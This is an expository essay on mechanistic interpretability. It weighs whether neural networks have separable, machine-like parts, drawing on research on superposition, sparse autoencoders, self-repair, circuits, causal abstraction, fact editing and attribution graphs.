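Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that a network's layers need not match the steps of its computation. They propose rewriting a network into simpler, more separate parts without changing what it computes, much as one could rewrite B as A. The rewritten network could be easier to explain, but it may respond differently to an ablation, so researchers still have to check how its parts correspond to the original ones.

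### Neurons that share their work

Early researchers mostly hoped that networks would resemble A. Sharkey and colleagues trace this hope to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. By 2017 several groups had found artificial neurons that respond to unrelated things, and neuroscientists had found similar cells in brains. Hu and colleagues also point out that how selectively a neuron responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. But researchers have also found neurons with a clear meaning that do affect behaviour.

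On the superposition hypothesis, the mixing goes further than in B, which has as many hidden units as inputs. Suppose a network has to represent three properties with only two units. It could give them three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

- property 1: (1, 0)
- property 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- property 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only property 1 is present, a later unit that reads along its direction gets 1. Units that read along the other two directions get −0.5, which the usual rule turns into zero, so the network reads all three correctly. But if properties 1 and 2 are both present, the units for those two properties each get only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only if the properties rarely occur together.

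Superposition also makes ablation less precise. Suppose only property 2 is present and we remove the direction for property 1. The reading for property 2 falls from 1 to 0.75, even though we removed the correct direction for property 1. Large networks have room for many directions that are almost at right angles, as Williams and colleagues describe, so each pair interferes much less than in this example. Still, if superposition is common, even the right parts can be isolated only approximately.

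### Sparse autoencoders and the missing list of parts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. "Feature" here means the internal pattern, not a property of the input. An autoencoder gives each feature in its list a strength, usually zero, and tries to rebuild the activations at one place in a network by adding up the features' directions:

rebuilt activations = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + … + a constant

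Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstructing its input inaccurately and for using many features at once. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of features in the list.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a dictionary's features form a "canonical" set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of indivisible items.

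To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If this improved the rebuilding, the smaller dictionary had been missing something, and if it worsened it, the two dictionaries overlapped. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

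To test whether features are indivisible, researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a large dictionary. This autoencoder described each feature using about four simpler ones on average and accounted for 55% of the variation among the directions. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked out the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

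Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with six features could describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". One with nine features could have a feature for each combination and use only "blue square". Because training discourages using several features at once, it favours the nine combinations even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

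These results count against using an autoencoder's dictionary as a parts list, but they are weak evidence about whether networks have parts. The divisions may come from the autoencoder rather than the network. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

The random numbers used to start an autoencoder's training also affect which features it finds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only these numbers. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

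Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. Their individual directions changed each time, but they lay in roughly the same region of activation space, much as different pairs of axes can be drawn on the same plane. The region may be a real part of the network's organization even if the individual directions are not.

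Other estimates of stability vary widely. Barez and colleagues say that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the starting point changes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched between runs for an autoencoder with a dictionary of only 15 features, and cites a figure of about 30% for large dictionaries. A division into a few broad categories is easier to reproduce, but whether those categories are useful parts depends on what someone wants to explain.

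### Do the parts have distinct roles?

A more direct test is to remove the parts that matter for one task and see whether other tasks survive. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this with five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated which 10% of the parts mattered most. They counted a part as belonging to the task's circuit if it was in that 10% for at least half of the examples. They tried this with large parts (attention heads and MLP blocks) and with individual neurons.

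| Main method of finding circuits | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |

The same large parts mattered for most examples of a task, but they mattered almost as much for the other tasks. Ablating a task's neurons hurt performance on that task much more than ablating another task's neurons did, but different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders on one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

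The result for large parts is compatible with each part having a distinct role. A car without a fuel pump can't climb hills or tow a trailer, but the pump still has a definite job. Li and Subramani suggest that networks may likewise have general-purpose parts that many tasks use. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks. But an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and ablating a block removes the effects of all of them, so the experiment can't show whether the block has one general job or many specialized ones.

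The result for neurons is harder to reconcile with a machine, which normally uses the same parts each time it does the same thing. But some of the inconsistency may come from the methods. Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate which parts matter, and the two agreed on only 23% of the large parts that either one assigned to a task. Their main method found a larger overlap, 56%, between the circuits for two *different* tasks.

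Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the large parts that belonged to addition and not to another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. A single network may therefore add in a more machine-like way than it answers science questions.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that circuits for tasks with exact mathematical rules were compact, while those for natural language were more spread out and less modular.

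### Self-repair

Language models often compensate for a missing part, unlike a clock, whose remaining gears don't make up for a lost one. Researchers call this self-repair. They first noticed it in a task where the model has to end a sentence with the right name. For example, if John and Mary are out shopping and John hands someone a drink, the name should be "Mary". When the researchers ablated the attention heads that supply the name, other heads partly compensated.

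Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and each attention head contributes directly to that score. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

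Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They found self-repair in several families of models, in one case measured over a million tokens of text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to normalization, the step that divides the final residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream slightly smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for slightly more. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks enough to increase the result by 2%. The new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of only 0.21, even though no other part of the network has started doing what the head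 did.

Rushing and Nanda traced more of the repair to neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier parts contribute. When an earlier part is removed, these neurons have less to cancel. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just removing this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it gradually. Let d stand for its strength, so that 1 is normal, 0 means that it carries no information about truth, and −1 means that it has the value for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later part to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

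contribution = a + g × d

Here a and g are fixed numbers for each part. Suppose a is 1 and g is −3. With the normal signal, the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the correct answer. Without the signal, it contributes 1. The part follows the same rule in both cases, but to an experimenter who removes the signal, it would appear to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative g a counterweight.

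By contrast, the contribution of a backup system that switched on in an emergency would stay level until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at three signal strengths and used them to predict the results at two strengths in between. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a part's contribution varied. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. They could also partly predict the size of g from the network's weights alone.

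These experiments cover one main task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights connect them to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common in other tasks or parts. The causes of repair also seem to vary. In their experiments, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates several sources of repair in a larger version of GPT-2. When the experimenters ablated ten heads, parts that had been suppressing the answer did so less, but other remaining parts supplied more of the repair, 0.51 out of a total of 0.97. Those other parts could also be counterweights, if their contributions follow a similar rule. The repair also occurred when the experimenters stored the weights less precisely instead of deleting anything, so it is not just a side effect of removing whole heads.

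Networks other than language models also repair themselves. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured compensation in a network that processes images. It compared the effect of removing a block with the effect of equally large changes unrelated to what the block had computed, and found that the compensation depended on the content of the change, not just its size.

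Self-repair makes it harder to isolate parts, because the damage after an ablation may understate what the missing part did. But it does not show that the parts lack distinct roles. A part that always counteracts another by a fixed proportion has a definite role. If another part does take over, the network resembles *E. coli* rerouting its processing of glucose, which Arnon Levy still counts as orderly.

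### Circuits that recur

The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks have the same parts. If it were true, different researchers would be more likely to agree on what a network's parts are. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, say that the attempt to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure" if the hypothesis were false. This seems too strong, since someone could still understand one very important network, but researchers would have to start again with every new model.

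A pattern that recurs across trained networks is better evidence that they are machine-like if the pattern is an arrangement of parts that do different things. Recurrence alone isn't enough, because gases in different boxes obey the same law of pressure even though their molecules have no individual roles.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found such an arrangement. They studied models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion adjustable numbers, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. One of their tasks was the sentence about John and Mary. Its circuit included

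- induction heads, which help to continue a repeated pattern,
- copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared, in this case "John", and
- name-mover heads, which find the right name and copy it.

These kinds of head appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes. During training, individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others started doing it, but the overall method stayed the same. A trained network's weights are fixed while it runs, so this turnover does not affect its stability in use. But it suggests that looking for the method in a new model is better than looking for any particular head.

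*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in five models from the same family under five conditions, repeating each search three times. Depending on the model, 57% to 82% of the connections found under all five conditions turned up in all three searches, compared with about 1% of those found under only one condition. With the shared connections alone, the models gave the correct token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability they gave it with the full circuit. Much of what a single search finds may therefore be accidental, but a core of connections is not.

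Results across model families are more mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction* found that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52% to 82% similar in structure across three families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks combining several steps differed between architectures in models with about a billion parameters. It warns that a circuit found in one company's model may not exist in another's.

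*What, Where, and How* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile such findings. It compared two models that write computer code and found that both had circuits for the same concepts, but processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently. Because it covers only two models, the comparison does not show which difference in their training was responsible. If the pattern holds more widely, researchers can expect a new network to do some of the same jobs, but will have to look for the parts that do them.

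### Training networks to have separable parts

Engineers can also try to make networks more machine-like. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on computer code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest, which were most of them, to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

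They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task well when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

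The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes (neurons and the channels they read from and write to) and nine connections. It works as follows:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron is positive for one type of mark and negative for the other.
3. When the model has to close the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
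4. The copied signal makes the matching mark more likely.

This is machine-like by almost any standard. The parts have different functions, which they perform by acting on particular neighbours. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit.

A circuit for closing lists was messier, but it let Gao and colleagues predict an error. Code sometimes contains a list inside another list, which needs two closing brackets instead of one. The model estimated how deeply the lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to leave out a bracket. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

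Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

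Many parts are hard to interpret even in sparse models, though sparse training helps. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short description of those places, which they checked on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

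These experiments show that a transformer *can* do some simple tasks in a machine-like way. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because training forced the sparse ones to have few connections. The larger circuits in ordinary networks are also ambiguous, because Gao and colleagues built circuits from individual neurons and channels. A circuit built this way for Network B would include every unit, even though B has two cleanly separate directions.

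Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test with a different task. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the ordinary model also has something like a separate part for the type of quotation mark, spread over many units.

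### The case against looking for clockwork

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that mechanistic interpretability will ever explain advanced AI. They say the word "mechanistic" suggests clockwork, which people can take apart and understand step by step. But AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, with huge numbers of components and countless weak connections between them. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think explaining an AI model one neuron or circuit at a time is just as hopeless.

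If a network consists of countless weak connections, it is not "nearly decomposable" in Herbert Simon's sense, and methods that assume separate parts will probably fail. But Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly infer the weak connections from the models' size and power. Experiments suggest that how well a network divides into parts varies by task. One or two neurons carry much of the answer to a true-or-false question, but for most tasks the neurons that matter change from one example to the next.

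Their argument also depends on reading "mechanistic" in the machine sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a testable causal explanation, which does not need machine-like parts. We can explain exactly why Network B outputs (0.16, −0.12) when h1 is zero, although its units share all their work. Williams and colleagues regard no level of mechanism as more real than another, and they reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. A meteorologist who explains a storm by a cold front also gives causes, though not at the level of molecules.

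This reply shows that a network without machine-like parts can still have a mechanism, but not that anyone could understand that mechanism. A list of every multiplication in a large language model would be a complete causal explanation, but nobody could use it. Explanations of machine-like systems can be short because each part has its own job and we can ignore most of the others.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is therefore the one about length. They doubt that a paragraph could capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If one could, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the risks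 are often greatest.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short explanation of everything a large model does, but it is less persuasive about single behaviours. The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections, and it would not matter if someone could replace it with a few lines of code. Short explanations also do not always miss rare cases, since the explanation of how a model closes lists predicted one. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry, that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

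Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying one task in a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and the parts they found explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, the company announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay appeared six months before the work on sparse transformers, which produced a better result than any they cite. However, that work does not resolve their complaint about scale, because it concerns small models and simple tasks.

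They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. As evidence, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when entire layers are removed, which suggests to them that studying individual components reveals little.

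But a pattern across many neurons can itself be a part, like the directions in Network B. If strengthening one pattern makes a model more honest and doesn't change its other behaviour, the pattern has a distinct role. Representation engineering works best when networks are machine-like in this way, even if their individual neurons don't have distinct roles. Researchers who use it have to check what else changes when they alter a pattern, just as circuit researchers have to check what else an ablation damages.

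## What a causal finding about a network shows

If researchers ablate part of a network and the network's behaviour changes, they have found a cause. Whether they have found anything more depends on what else they tested. Hu and colleagues say that interpretability research has no general rules for inferring claims about mechanisms from such results, and they separate several claims that people often confuse. The table lists these claims roughly from weakest to strongest, then adds a final one based on the machine sense of "mechanism".

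| Claim | Evidence for it | What it lets someone predict or change |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Someone can read it off the activations | The property, for inputs similar to those tested |
| The network uses the information | Changing the information changes later steps or the output as expected | The output, by changing the information |
| A component matters | Ablating or altering it changes the behaviour | That altering the component will have some effect |
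| The component has a stated role | The effect takes the form that the role implies, and other things stay the same | What the effect of a new intervention will be |
| The roles are organized in a stated way | Interventions on connections, or on several components at once, change the steps in between as expected | The effects of combined changes, and the step at which an error arose |
| The parts are separable, as in a machine | Each part keeps its role when other parts or the inputs change | The whole system's behaviour from its parts, and the result of replacing one part |

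### From presence to organization

To test whether a network's activations contain information about a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those activations. A probe might detect whether a sentence is in the past tense, for example, but the network may never use this information. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode linguistic properties that they don't need for their task. Similarly, neuroscientists can read the category of an object from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorize the object.

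An intervention can show that a component matters, but it can also mislead. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, yet the birds recover their song after the region is permanently destroyed. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does. Self-repair in language models can cause the opposite error by hiding part of what a component does.

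A simple example shows how far apart mattering and having a role can be. Suppose two components send signals a and b to a later part of a network, which outputs the larger of the two:

y = max(a, b)

If a and b are both 3, y is 3. Removing either one (setting it to zero) leaves y at 3, but removing both reduces y to 0. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

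Removing both shows that the pair matters but not what either component does. The network might instead use b only as a backup, when a is zero. The two rules give the same results for every ablation, and only a different kind of intervention separates them:

| Rule | Nothing removed | a removed | b removed | Both removed | a lowered to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output the larger signal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
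| Output a, or b if a is zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Researchers can't solve this problem by trying every combination, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Hu and colleagues recommend first saying what a component is supposed to do, then working out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities it should change, and which it should leave alone.

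An experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement illustrates the step from roles to organization. During the wait, activity in a region on each side of the brain predicted which movement the mouse would make. Each side might have held the plan independently, or the two might have depended on each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and that each can restore the other. As with a and b, the experimenters had to intervene on both components to learn how the components were arranged.

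### Many explanations of one small network

Even thorough testing may leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and to output 1 if the first check is true and the second is false. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and to output 1 if either check is true.

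Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they ran each part of the network on its own, with everything else deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. There were about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
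- Starting from two algorithms for XOR, they looked for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested these by intervening. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of fitting them.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network to do several logical tasks at once reduced the number.

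The totals exaggerate the disagreement. The first method tests whether a circuit *can* do the task alone, not whether the whole network relies on it. Applied to the example of the larger signal, it would count three circuits, because *a* alone, *b* alone and the two together would each give the correct output of 3, although a single description covers them all. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring that the parts left out of a circuit make no difference, which would exclude some candidates. The result that two different algorithms both passed the intervention tests is harder to dismiss. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

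Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed, so the explanations they counted are rivals. A pluralist therefore cannot reconcile them by saying that different explanations suit different purposes, as Williams and colleagues argue about ways of dividing a network. For many uses, it is reasonable to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, but someone who adopts this standard should not claim to have found *the* algorithm that the network follows.

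Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case outside their experiments, in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

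*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without identifying what that way is. Its method makes many variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then compares their activations. One test used networks designed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, some by sorting the list and others by counting. The average similarity score was 0.43 between different sorting designs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. If the method works for large models, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one, but they would still have to explain the small model.

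### Matching a network to an algorithm

The intervention tests that Méloux and colleagues used come from the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this theory in *Causal Abstraction* to say when a simple algorithm is faithful to a network's detailed calculations. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states map onto the algorithm's steps so that interventions on the network have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

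One of their examples is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and then compares the two results. To find out whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers can use an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on a triangle and a triangle, followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
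2. They run it on another input, in which the second pair does match.
3. They take the activations that supposedly record whether the second pair matches, and copy them from the second run into the first.

If the network follows the algorithm and the researchers have chosen the right activations, the network's answer should change to "true" after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

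An algorithm can match all of a network's ordinary outputs and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2:

- h1 = x1 − x2, or zero if this is negative
- h2 = x2 − x1, or zero if this is negative
- h3 = x1 + x2
- output = half of (h1 + h2 + h3)

For inputs 5 and 3, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues summarize h1 and h2 as the answer to one question, whether x1 is at least as large as x2. Their simplified algorithm checks this and outputs x1 if the answer is "yes" and x2 if it is "no", which is always correct. If we run the network on 5 and 3 but replace h1 and h2 with their values from a run on 2 and 9, which are 0 and 7, the network outputs half of 0 + 7 + 8, or 7.5. If we make the corresponding change to the algorithm by switching its answer to "no", it outputs 3. The two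 units also carry the size of the difference between the inputs, which the algorithm leaves out, although Geiger and colleagues present it as an exact abstraction.

The translation between network and algorithm creates a further problem. Researchers usually restrict it to linear maps, such as the change of directions that separated the mixed units of Network B. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that can do the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

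- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

If the activations in a layer identify the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The translation then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, whatever the network was doing.

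Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained complicated translations for language models on the task of ending a sentence with the right name, as in the example of John and Mary. The translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only for a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

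This makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. There is also evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear translation would miss. Testing the translation on unfamiliar cases seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested theirs on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. A translation that captured how a model finds the right name should not depend on the particular names. The test has to be demanding, though, because the same translation did well on new sentences with familiar names.

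Interchange interventions change a network's output, so a high score is always a causal finding. Whether it also supports a claim about the network's organization depends on the translation between the network and the algorithm. A linear translation succeeds only if each step of the algorithm has its own directions in the network, and those directions are good candidates for parts with distinct roles. If the translation is unrestricted, the parts may exist only in the translation and not in the network.

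### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers once hoped that finding where a language model stores a fact would tell them where to change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find such places. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. If researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then copy activations from the run without noise into the noisy run, a few layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

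On average, Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in fairly early MLP layers. They then built an editing method called ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one such layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing results predict where a fact can be edited successfully. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to overwrite each one at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the causal tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Causal tracing suggested that many facts were stored outside the layers people normally edit, but editing the usual layers still worked.

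Hase and colleagues found that tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, whether they used ROME or other editing methods, and whether they replaced facts, erased them or strengthened them. The ROME result alone could be open to objection, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain.

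Tracing and editing appear to give different information about a network. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence. Editing shows which weights can be changed to alter the output, and a change in one layer can override information from another, much as a sorting office can correct an address that was written wrongly elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer, and knowing where a fact is stored may not help with editing it.

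Hase and colleagues thought interpretability would probably help with editing in some cases. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions later, more direct tests of the practical value of explanations, in which researchers used features from sparse autoencoders to make models forget information and to build more robust classifiers. It treats usefulness on such tasks as one virtue of an explanation among several, which fits the results of the editing experiments. A true explanation may not help with a particular task, and an intervention can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

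### Studying a substitute for the network

Researchers can build a clearer substitute for a network and explain that instead of the network's own tangled units. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, takes this approach. Its method produces attribution graphs, which show the steps a language model takes to get from one particular prompt to the next token.

The substitute replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate them. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

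The researchers then adapt the substitute to a single prompt. They fix which tokens each attention head attends to, and the numbers used for normalization, at their values in the original model. According to rakaar's summary of the method, *Paper of the Day*, this makes the interactions between features linear. The effects of different features therefore add up, and researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to the next.

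Two things remain unexplained. The first is whatever the transcoder gets wrong. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making the graphs, includes "error nodes" to account for these errors. Suppose the original MLPs add 10 to the score of a word, but the features account for only 7. An error node adds the other 3, which makes the total correct for that prompt but doesn't explain where the 3 came from. These errors can change the model's prediction. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another summary, reports that the largest transcoder led to the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts.

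The second gap is that the graph can't explain why each head attends where it does, because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. In the sentence about John and Mary, attending to the right name is a large part of the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, from 2026, addresses this gap with a method that looks for the signals that make a head attend from one token to another. The method works on the original model rather than a substitute.

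Researchers check a graph by setting a feature in the original model to a chosen value and seeing whether the model's output changes as the graph implies. They need this check because two systems can give the same outputs but respond differently to interventions, as Networks A and B did. A successful check supports a claim about what that feature does on that prompt. It doesn't show that the graph includes everything important, or that the model would take the same steps with a different prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) therefore says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

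### Understanding a system well enough to trust it

People sometimes argue that a system is safe to use because researchers understand how it works. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to rank patients' messages by urgency, and researchers find a feature in the model that responds to descriptions of chest pain. Suppressing the feature lowers the urgency score, and strengthening it raises the score.

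If "the researchers have found the mechanism" means only that they have found a cause, the hospital can already expect the feature to affect the ranking of messages like the ones tested. It can also set up an alarm for messages that mention chest pain but do not activate the feature. If the model ranks an urgent message too low, engineers can check whether the feature was responsible.

The hospital might also want to conclude that

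- the model will treat unusual messages about chest pain in the same way,
- adjusting the feature will not affect how the model ranks other messages, and
- nothing irrelevant, such as a patient's spelling, affects the score.

None of these follows from the causal finding. The first two would be reasonable if the model were machine-like in that its parts kept their roles from one message to the next and did not interfere with one another. Engineers who have tested the parts of a clock and know how they fit together can predict how it will run tomorrow. The third conclusion also requires a complete list of the parts that affect the score, because an undiscovered part could change the score in ways that people who understand all the others would not expect.

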